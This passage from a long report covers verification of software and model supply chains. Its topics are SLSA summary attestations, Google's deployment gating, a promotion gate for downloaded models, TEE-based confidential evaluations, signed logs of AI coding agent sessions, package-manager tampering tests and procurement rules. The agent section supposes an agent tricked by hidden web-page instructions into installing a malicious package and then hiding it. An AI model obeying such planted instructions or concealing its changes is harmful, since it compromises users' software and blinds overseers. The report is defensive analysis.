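    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The `configuration` entry identifies the set of prompts, so the team can't pass off an easy test as a hard one. The format has no field for a score, so a model that barely reached the accuracy threshold and one that far exceeded it would both get `PASSED`. The customer would have to open the linked report to see the difference.

Vulnerability scans have their own predicate. The sample record in *VulnsV2* (García Veytia, 2025) lists the scanner's version and exact commit, the vulnerability database and when it was last updated, each finding with its severity, and the scan's start and finish times. The database's date matters because a clean result from an old database is no evidence about vulnerabilities discovered since. The scanner's version can also matter. After attackers published the malicious version 0.69.4 of the Trivy scanner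 in March 2026, customers with such records could have searched them to see which suppliers had used it.

### A summary signed by a verifier

A single release may come with provenance, several scans, an evaluation and more records for each dependency. Few customers want to check them all, and some producers don't want to publish them. According to SLSA, a producer might need to keep the details private to protect a supplier's identity, or to avoid revealing that a release contains an unannounced security fix. A verifier can instead check the records and sign its conclusion in a verification summary attestation (VSA).

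As in other in-toto statements, the `subject` field of a VSA contains the artifact's digest. The predicate has these fields:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `verifier` | Who checked the artifact | Yes |
| `timeVerified` | When they checked it | No |
| `resourceUri` | Normally the address where customers should get the artifact | Yes |
| `policy` | The policy applied | Yes, but its digest is only recommended |
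| `inputAttestations` | The records examined, with their digests | No |
| `verificationResult` | `PASSED` or `FAILED` | Yes |
| `verifiedLevels` | The SLSA levels the artifact reached | Yes |
| `dependencyLevels` | How many dependencies reached each level | No |
| `slsaVersion` | The version of SLSA used | No |

A valid verification summary attestation (VSA) can omit both the date and the evidence, so a cautious customer should insist on both. The `verifiedLevels` field also accepts custom values, as long as they don't start with `SLSA_`. A verifier could use one to record that a model passed an agreed safety evaluation.

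Customers check a verification summary attestation (VSA) much as they check provenance. SLSA tells them to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, so that they reject, for example, a summary GitHub signed in the name of Google's verifier. It also warns that a VSA gives no protection if the verifier is compromised. An attacker who controlled the verifier could get any artifact accepted with one false summary, without forging the records behind it.

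It matters who runs the verifier. GitLab originally planned a single pipeline component that would both sign the provenance and issue the VSA. *SLSA Level 3 Provenance Attestations ADR 001*, a GitLab design decision from April 2025, split the component in two because a program that checks its own output provides no independent verification. GitLab accepted that the split would require some extra maintenance and another pipeline stage.

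Two components that run in the same pipeline with the same credentials are not independent, because an attacker who takes over the pipeline controls both. GitLab's design lets them have separate identities and permissions, and lets verification happen after publication, but requires neither. The decision also left open which policies the verifier should apply by default and what should happen when verification fails.

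A later gate can also require a VSA from an earlier one. Gradle, which makes build software, documents a gate that opens only if a named earlier verifier has issued a `PASSED` summary under a named policy.

### How Google decides what may run

Google has long used provenance to decide what may run in its data centres. Its system, Binary Authorization for Borg, predates SLSA, which adopted some of its main ideas. Borg, the software that starts and manages Google's programs, launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

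Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that each service has its own policy, and changing the policy requires a code review. By default, the program must have provenance that traces it to readable source code, and the code must come from an approved place in Google's repository, which normally means a second engineer has reviewed it. The settings used to start the program must go through the same process.

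When an employee asks Borg to start a program, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If it complies, the controller issues a certificate that the program uses to identify itself to other services. If it doesn't, Borg refuses to start it, even when the employee has permission to deploy. At least once a day, the system also checks running programs against the latest policies and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

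In an emergency, engineers can override the block if they give a reason. The system logs the deployment and notifies the service's owners and a central security team. An attacker with a stolen account could also use the override, but the owners and security team would know immediately. LiteLLM responded to urgency less safely in October 2026 by relaxing its approval rule for every release.

Google exempts machine-learning code from human review before deployment because it says such review doesn't suit iterative development. This is understandable, since a researcher may change an experiment many times a day. But Google doesn't name the controls it uses instead, so its account offers little guidance on how to control a training run.

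Google sells a similar service to its cloud customers. Google Cloud describes policies that require an image to come from a particular build system, meet a vulnerability policy or qualify for promotion to the next environment. Lees and Chuvakin describe a pipeline in which the build, the scan and the quality check each sign an attestation. They argue that if an attacker compromised the scanner, the image would still have to satisfy the other rules. Their argument holds only if the scanner can't access the other steps' signing keys, a separation that LiteLLM's pipeline lacked in March 2026.

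Lees and Chuvakin also report that Google first had the system log violations without blocking anything. Its operations staff then spent their time fixing problems that blocking would have prevented, so Google now usually enforces policies on new projects almost from the start.

### A gate for models from elsewhere

Google mostly deploys software from its own build system, which signs provenance for every build. A team that downloads a model from a public hub may get no signed records. Tan and colleagues designed a "promotion gate" for this situation. It checks an artifact before admitting it to a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate looks for six claims about training and six about the release.

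| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Dataset versions and sampling rules | Name, version and digest |
| Training scripts, configuration and commits | File format, with unsafe formats banned |
| Packages and container image | Whether the release contains custom code |
| Training settings and random seeds | Scan results and tool versions |
| Type of accelerator and its drivers | Summary of evaluations |
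| Start and end times, log checksum and output digests | Permissions needed, such as network access |

The gate verifies any signatures, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact. It holds a quarantined artifact until a person has looked at it. It also records the reasons for each decision, so that the person knows what is missing.

In the design's worked example, a team downloads a model and tokenizer with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines them and requests a safe format or signed provenance. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and an unexpected network connection would justify blocking it. A stricter team could block the model immediately because the format already breaks the rules.

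This design has not yet been evaluated, so nobody knows how well it works. Tan and colleagues intend to test it on a malicious package, a collection of malicious Hugging Face files, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so their planned measurements of false alarms and exceptions will be at least as important. If a team's scanner raised as many false alarms as PickleScan does, the team could spend much of its time releasing good models from quarantine.

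### One policy, two releases

Suppose a hospital wants to run the example team's container image on its own servers. It writes this policy for its deployment system:

```
Image: registry.example/team/assistant

1. Provenance    from ci.example/hosted-builder,
                 source git.example/team/assistant, official version tag
2. Image scan    names this image's digest, no serious findings,
                 database less than 7 days old at the time of the scan
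3. Weights scan  names the weights listed in the provenance,
                 no executable code found
4. Evaluation    names the same weights, result PASSED

Record missing, or digests differ:              quarantine
Bad signature, wrong source or failed check:    block
Otherwise:                                      allow
```

The hospital also lists who may sign each record. Rules 3 and 4 work only if the provenance lists the weights. SLSA doesn't guarantee that it will, so the hospital treats a missing entry as a missing record. The team then publishes two releases.

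| Record | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: image | `9f2c...` | `6ad3...` |
| Provenance: weights | `c07a...` | `82be...` |
| Image scan | `9f2c...`, no serious findings | `6ad3...`, no serious findings |
| Weights scan | `c07a...`, no code found | `5d17...`, no code found |
| Evaluation | `c07a...`, `PASSED` | `82be...`, `PASSED` |
| Decision | Allow | Quarantine |

All the signatures are valid and every check passed, but for version 1.5 the scanner read weights with the digest `5d17...`, while the image contains weights with the digest `82be...`. Somebody replaced the file between the scan and the evaluation. The team's own gates did not detect the replacement because both jobs reported success on the same commit.

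The replacement may be innocent, since merging the adapter again or re-saving the weights in another format would also change the digest. But an attacker could have made the same change, and the hospital can't tell who did, so quarantine suits the case better than an outright block. The team can explain the change, scan the weights that are actually in the image and sign a new record. If that scan is clean, the hospital can admit version 1.5 without a new build.

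*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) sets out more general conditions for accepting evidence at a gate. A record must refer to the exact artifact and the policy in force, still be current, and come from a sufficiently independent source. Koch also limits what each source can establish, so a passing unit test can't count as human approval. Like Tan and colleagues, Koch has no results from production use.

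Another of Koch's rules is that a pass doesn't count if a trusted source has also reported a failure for the same claim. This would help with noisy evaluations, where repeated attempts can turn a fail into a pass. But a team that signs its own results can withhold the failures, so the rule is much more useful if an outside evaluator publishes every attempt. The hospital should count failures only from evaluators it trusts, or anyone could block a release with a false report.

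### What if the signed claim is false?

The hospital admitted version 1.4 because the team's own evaluation job signed a passing result, but the job might have had a bug or the team might have lied. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or that its claims are true. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) raises the same problem for research results. In-toto and Sigstore can tie a file to a build process, but they don't tie a reported accuracy to the computation that produced it.

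The hospital cannot tell from a signature alone whether the claim is true. For an open-weight model of this size, the best way to find out is to rerun the test. If each of the 3,000 safety prompts takes 200 tokens, the whole test would take about 50 minutes and cost 72 cents, at the speed and price that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured for an ordinary cloud GPU in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The scores may differ slightly because of rounding and random sampling, so the hospital would have to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

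Anyone who repeats a test needs both the model's weights and the test questions. Evaluators often keep their questions secret because a model that has seen them in training can get a misleadingly high score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

An independent evaluator can keep the questions secret and sign the result under its own name. The hospital must then trust the evaluator's competence and honesty, but the evaluator has less reason than the producer to favour the model, unless the producer is paying it. Independent evaluation works well when the evaluator can download the weights, but developers of proprietary models rarely hand them over, and testing through a developer's service exposes the questions to that developer.

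Third, the operator can record the intermediate steps of a computation in a form it can't change later, and let an auditor recompute a random sample. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this method to fine-tuning and answering prompts, and argues that running those jobs entirely inside protected hardware is impractical for large models. Sampling takes less computation than a full repeat, but as with quantized files, it can easily miss a small change.

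### Running the evaluation where neither side can interfere

If both the weights and the questions must stay secret, the two sides can run the evaluation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program ran. The processor contains a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the processor signs the hashes. The processor also encrypts the memory so the machine's owner can't read it.

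Outsiders can interpret those hashes only if they know which software each one corresponds to. Trask and colleagues therefore build their software reproducibly from public source code, so that anyone can rebuild it and get the expected hashes. The processor's lowest-level software is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

In the protocol that Schnabl and colleagues propose, the developer and the auditor first check the TEE's signed hashes. The developer then sends encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a record linking the result to the digests of the weights, code and questions, and publishes the record in a public log.

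The developer could still submit a well-behaved model for testing and give users a different one. With open weights, the hospital can rule this out by comparing digests. If users can reach the model only through an online service, Schnabl and colleagues propose running the service in a TEE too, so that each answer comes with evidence that the tested weights produced it.

They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their TEE couldn't use a GPU and had limited memory, so they used a 4-bit version of the model.

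| | CPU with TEE, 4-bit | Same number of CPU cores, no TEE, 4-bit | GPU, no TEE, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio for the CPU without the TEE. With the TEE, the ratio is about 48. The 3,000-prompt test would still cost only about $35. The delay is a bigger problem, since the test would take nearly four days.

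The lower accuracy comes mainly from the smaller format and a shorter limit on the text the model could process, not from the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could also quantize the model inside a TEE and use the quantized model's result as an approximation of the full model's. Because quantization can change a model's behaviour, the hospital should accept the result only for the version that was tested.

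GPUs with built-in TEE support have since removed most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Size is now the main obstacle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, existing GPU TEEs could not yet protect a job spread over several GPUs. The example team's 16 GB model fits easily on one GPU, but the largest models need several.

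In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's proprietary model on another's private benchmark. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, using private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. They also tested it with Singapore's AI safety institute on prompts about harmful content in a local context. A similar trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of data.

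The pilot shows that parties with competing interests can still run a confidential test. The test's secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the users. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators were relying heavily on the chip manufacturers.

Researchers have broken the protections of several trusted execution environments (TEEs). Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so that outsiders can choose which result to trust. But each extra machine gives an attacker another chance to steal the model weights or the test questions. A TEE also does not improve a weak test.

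The same hardware can protect a build. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system that compiles software inside a TEE and puts the digest of the SLSA provenance into the statement the processor signs. The customer then needs to trust the processor and the published build software, but not the company that runs the build machine.

### Signed records of what an AI coding agent did

Build provenance starts from a commit, and AI agents now write many of the commits. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, cite an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive that AI generates 75% of Google's new code. Once an agent's session ends, nobody can question it about a commit, and the commit itself doesn't show which model wrote it, which tools the model used or what instructions it received.

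In October 2026, Kainan and Hershman proposed recording this information in another in-toto attestation. The software that runs the agent logs each session, including prompts, replies and tool calls. When somebody commits the code, the software signs a record that has the commit as its subject and includes the digests of the session logs. The record must also name the software and a person accountable for the work.

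Suppose an agent adds a package to the example team's training script, and the package later turns out to be malicious. The team could use the image's provenance to find the commit that added the package, and the commit's record to find the agent's session. The session log might show that the agent had read a web page with hidden instructions to install the package. The team could then search its other records for sessions that had read the same page.

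In the proposed system, a second program reads the logs and signs a judgement of whether the agent followed company policy and kept to its task. A gate checks both records before deployment and doesn't treat a missing record as a pass. Checking simple rules, such as a list of approved models, only requires comparing fields. It is harder to judge whether a change matches a written request, and a signed judgement may still be wrong.

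A policy also has to require the right fields. The proposed format makes the names of the language models and human reviewers optional, so a valid record could omit two of the facts a customer would most want to know. The logs have to be stored where the agent can't edit them, since an agent that was tricked into adding malicious code might also be tricked into hiding it. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of the system but report no results from using it.

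## Who verifies these records, and who requires them?

A signed record protects users only if software checks it. Package managers, which download and install software, are well placed to do this because they handle every file before it runs. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) describes a test of 25 popular package managers against a compromised registry, in which only two detected tampering in every package they downloaded.

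### Twenty-five package managers and a malicious registry

Ryan, who works at Trail of Bits, installed each package manager in a container with a small sample project. All traffic went through a proxy that the container trusted, so Ryan could rewrite anything the registry sent, as an intruder on the registry's web servers could. The proxy added malicious code to popular packages, and the attack succeeded if the sample project ran that code. The simulated intruder had no private signing keys, so a package manager that verified signatures had a fair chance of detecting the tampering.

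Ryan tested each package manager on its default settings, with and without a lockfile. A lockfile lists the exact version of every dependency in a project, often with its digest, so that later installs fetch the same files.

| Result | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Detected tampering in every package | 2 | Go, vcpkg |
| Detected it if the project had a lockfile | 9 | npm, pnpm, uv, Cargo |
| Needed a lockfile and extra steps | 5 | pip, Conda, Gradle |
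| Did not detect it with a lockfile, or had no lockfile | 9 | Maven, Composer, R |

Of the package managers examined, only Go verified signatures by default. Six others, including npm and Maven, could verify signatures if a developer configured them to. In nine more, the verification code was missing or incomplete. These included pip and uv, two of the main Python installers, which don't verify the attestations PyPI stores by default. vcpkg, which installs C and C++ libraries, had no signatures and relied on hashes.

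A lockfile protects less than a signature from a known source. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a hash in a lockfile shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer locked it, but not that it was ever the right file. A developer who added LiteLLM to a project on the morning of 24 March 2026 could have locked the digest of the malicious version, and every later check would have passed.

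The test also covers only one kind of attack. A package manager with a perfect score would still have installed the malicious LiteLLM, `mistralai` and TanStack releases, because the registries had accepted them as ordinary uploads. Ryan expects attackers to turn to the registries once developers become harder to compromise.

### How many records exist, and how many get checked?

PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the files uploaded that year had an attestation. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) counted packages instead of uploads. Across npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry), between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation or similar record for their latest version.

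*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found much higher shares on npm, where 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had signed provenance. These samples contain only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. They exclude the many packages that nobody updates any more, which lower the figures from Solarin and colleagues.

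A developer who mostly uses popular, active packages will therefore often find provenance, but a requirement that every dependency have it is harder to meet. Even if each of a project's 20 dependencies independently had a 90% chance of having provenance, all 20 would have it only 12% of the time.

Signing is less consistent for models. NVIDIA signs everything it publishes in its NGC Catalog, but Hugging Face did not sign uploaded models in late 2025. There seems to be no recent count of how many models its users sign themselves. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) included Hugging Face but predates OMS.

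These figures measure how many records producers create. There is less evidence on how often anyone checks them, and the best of it concerns AI coding assistants, which now install many packages for their users. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports 2,114 trials in which assistants built on six models could have consulted a research software project's signatures, attestations and component lists. The assistants opened at least one of these in 16 trials and never verified any.

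Better models did not do better. Fable, the most capable and expensive model in the study, cost 70 times as much per trial as the cheapest hosted one and opened no records in 50 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule. But the total across all six models suggests that assistants are unlikely to start checking on their own. The study recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant, so that it happens before any installation and is logged. This seems right, since comparing a signature with an expected identity doesn't require a language model's judgement.

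### Why most checks never happen

Most clients leave verifying attestations to the user. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, the registry shows a package's source commit and build file on the package's web page and checks that the commit still exists. To verify the attestation itself, users have to run a separate command after downloading the package.

Cluster admission checks can miss a model's weights. KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, often downloads the weights from cloud storage or Hugging Face while a service is starting. By then the cluster has already made its admission decision, based on a request that contained the model's address but not its files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes moving the check into KServe's downloader, which would compare the files with an expected digest or verify an OMS signature.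 Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The design was still only a proposal in July 2026.

A client also needs to know whose signature to expect. Few developers could name the right repository and workflow for each of their dependencies, so the obvious shortcut is trust on first use, where the client records the first signer it sees and raises an alarm if the signer later changes. Santos-Grueiro tried this on 165 packages with at least two signed releases, and it raised an alarm for 75.8% of them. Most of the alarms were false and avoidable. A Sigstore certificate includes the branch or version tag in the signer's identity, so the identity changes with every release if a project releases from tags.

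Ignoring branches and tags reduced the share to 13.9%. It would also have hidden the odd branch name in the provenance, which was the clearest warning in the Red Hat attack. As a compromise, Santos-Grueiro suggests accepting any tag but still comparing branches for projects that release from maintenance branches.

A strict check can also stop legitimate work. In November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own client, added an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. With this setting on, pnpm 10.29.3 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Among 997 recently updated packages, 76 installs failed.

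One release, `semver` 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023 the project fixed a vulnerability in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. In July a maintainer applied the same fix to version 6 and published it by hand, without provenance. This resembles an attacker publishing with a stolen password, so pnpm rejects the security fix as a "possible package takeover".

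Developers respond by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn the setting on, and 37.1% of them exempt at least one release. Most of these name an exact version, which is fairly safe, but 290 exempt a whole package, which would also let through a future compromised release.

Santos-Grueiro replayed the pnpm setting's rule on 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, all in packages that had published provenance or attestations before. In 15 of those 17 cases, the attackers could have passed the check by adding their own evidence, because pnpm checks the kind of evidence but not which repository it names. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41 releases without any signatures, so a small team with an hour to spare should probably set that up first.

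Something similar happened on the web. Websites could once tell browsers which keys to accept, but a site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors, and Chrome eventually removed the feature.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

If users and their software rarely check these records, a government could require producers to supply them and buyers to check them. In 2022 the United States told federal agencies to collect "attestations" from software producers, but in US procurement that word has meant a form rather than a signed record about a file.

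In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the memorandum required agencies to get a self-attestation from each software producer. On the standard form, the chief executive or an authorised employee declared that the company followed a set of secure development practices, including maintaining provenance for its own code and third-party components as far as feasible. Agencies received this declaration but not the provenance itself.

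Unlike an in-toto attestation, the form had no digest to compare with a file, and it could cover a company's entire product range. If SolarWinds had signed one before its build platform was compromised, nobody could have used the form to tell a tampered update from a clean one.

The form's one advantage was that it put a person's name to the claim, so the government could prosecute someone who knowingly signed a false form. A build platform's signature identifies a workflow, which can't be prosecuted. Because the two kinds of attestation are useful for different things, a buyer could reasonably want both.

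OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their own risk assessments. They may continue to use the form, and they may write contracts that require a producer to supply a current software bill of materials (SBOM) on request. For a cloud service, the SBOM should cover the system as it runs.

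Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) notes that the executive order behind the original framework was never rescinded. However, the administration had already dropped a January 2025 plan to write the form into the general federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). That plan would also have made the declarations machine-readable and required supporting evidence, bringing the two meanings of "attestation" somewhat closer together.

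Opinions differ on how much work the form required. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writes that SAFECode, an industry group, didn't find it especially burdensome and was more concerned that it covered only some of the recommended practices. SAFECode's members tend to be large companies with mature security programmes, so their experience is weak evidence of the burden on a firm with five employees. CyberScoop quoted a former Biden administration official who called the form's withdrawal the administration's first major step back on cybersecurity. The withdrawal was a step back from signed promises, but agencies lost no machine-checkable evidence, because the form had never provided any.

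### What the rules ask for

The form's questions came from the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST published as SP 800-218. The SSDF is voluntary and mainly describes a process. It recommends that producers define criteria for security checks, which gates can enforce. It also recommends giving customers a way to verify a release, such as a hash or signature, and collecting provenance data for each release's components. It doesn't prescribe a format for that data, so a producer could follow it with SLSA provenance or a simple list.

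NIST added a profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. It extends the same practices to model weights and training data. It recommends that producers hash or sign their models, check their data for signs of poisoning, and record where the data came from or document that they don't know. For the team with the 8-billion-parameter model, this would mean recording how little it knows about the base model's training data instead of leaving the field empty.

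The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess security risks, take due care when they use third-party components, handle vulnerabilities and sign a declaration that the product conforms. They must also draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, though they don't have to publish it. Under the Act, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents starts in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027.

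Products under the Act must protect programs against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must distribute updates securely. Signatures are an obvious way to do both. The Act does not require provenance, however, and a list of top-level dependencies would miss most of the packages in the AI stack that Cesarano and Monperrus assembled. The Act also defines a component as software or hardware, without mentioning model weights, so it isn't clear that the example team would have to list its base model.

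The EU AI Act uses "provenance" in another sense. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators that describes, among other things, the type and provenance of their training data. This is a written account, with no digests to compare. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exempt most companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because the duties normally apply only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and training an adapter takes far less.

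For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act requires event logs, measures against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained components, and a signed declaration of conformity. The declaration must identify the system unambiguously. A digest would do this well, but the Act doesn't require one. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

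| Rule | Process | Signed declaration | Inventory | Verifiable provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF and its AI profile | Recommended | No | Recommended | Recommended in part, with no set format |
| US procurement, 2022 to January 2026 | Required | Required | At the agency's request | No |
| US procurement since January 2026 | Up to each agency | Optional | Agency lists its own software; SBOM from producers optional | No |
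| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Required | Required | SBOM of at least top-level dependencies | No |
| EU AI Act | Required | Required for high-risk systems | Written description of training data | No |

None of the binding rules requires a record that a customer's software could compare with a downloaded file.

### Should provenance be compulsory?

Supporters of a mandate can point out that a missing record is rarely a useful warning today, because most packages never had one. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found attacks on 1,654 established packages. Only 17.5% of those packages had earlier evidence of the kind pnpm compares, and two large campaigns account for about half of that group. If every package had to publish provenance, an attacker with only a stolen upload token would stand out every time.

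Producers also have little incentive to act alone. Nesbitt concedes that signing normally adds some computing and configuration work with no visible benefit. The benefit comes when somebody tampers with a file, and much of it then goes to users who did none of that work. There is some evidence that outside intervention would help. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found that mandates increase the number of signatures, that dedicated tools improve their quality, and that maintainers who start signing tend to continue.

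The burden of a blanket mandate would fall mostly on small projects. A volunteer who publishes a library from a laptop twice a year would have to set up and secure a CI pipeline, and the TanStack attack showed how dangerous a badly secured one can be. Urgent fixes to old versions, like `semver` 6.3.1, would also have to go through the pipeline. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication. The Cyber Resilience Act is more sensible because it puts the duties on companies that sell products and largely exempts volunteers whose code those companies use.

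A mandate would also make producers more dependent on a few companies. According to Nesbitt, npm accepts provenance only from GitHub Actions and GitLab, and only from builds on cloud-hosted machines. It began accepting uploads from CircleCI through Trusted Publishing in April 2026, but without provenance. PyPI accepts only GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState as publishers. LiteLLM, which ran its pipeline on CircleCI in March 2026, would have had to move its releases to another company's service to publish attestations on PyPI. A serious vulnerability in one of these platforms could affect most existing provenance.

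The most serious objection to requiring these records is that producers may comply while nobody checks them. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, already requires a PGP signature on every file. Yet Maven doesn't verify those signatures unless a developer configures it to, and in Ryan's test it ran the tampered code. The mandate produced nearly universal signing but gave most users no protection against a compromised registry.

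Compulsory records might also be less informative than voluntary ones. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public information and compared the results with the published files. Packages with provenance had success rates 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points higher, depending on the registry, even when the researchers ignored the provenance and guessed the source commit by other means. Using the provenance raised the rate by at most 3.6 points, and slightly lowered it on RubyGems. Projects that publish provenance evidently already have tidier build processes, which other projects wouldn't gain by being forced to attach a record.

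In some cases the record listed the wrong commit. A release workflow may update the version number, save that change as a new commit and publish the result, while the provenance lists the commit that started the workflow. A customer who rebuilt from the listed commit would get a different file, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

Requiring every project to publish provenance seems premature while most package managers ignore it. Package managers should first verify provenance by default, starting with packages that already have attestations, where a failed check is usually meaningful. Registries can increase the number of packages with provenance without requiring it, as npm did in July 2025 when it made provenance automatic for Trusted Publishing from supported platforms.

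Large buyers can require these records now. Vought's memorandum leaves each agency free to set its own assurance policy, so an agency could require a vendor to supply SLSA provenance from a named builder with every release, and set its deployment system to reject releases without it. The vendor, which is being paid for the work, would bear the cost, and the agency's own systems would check every record.
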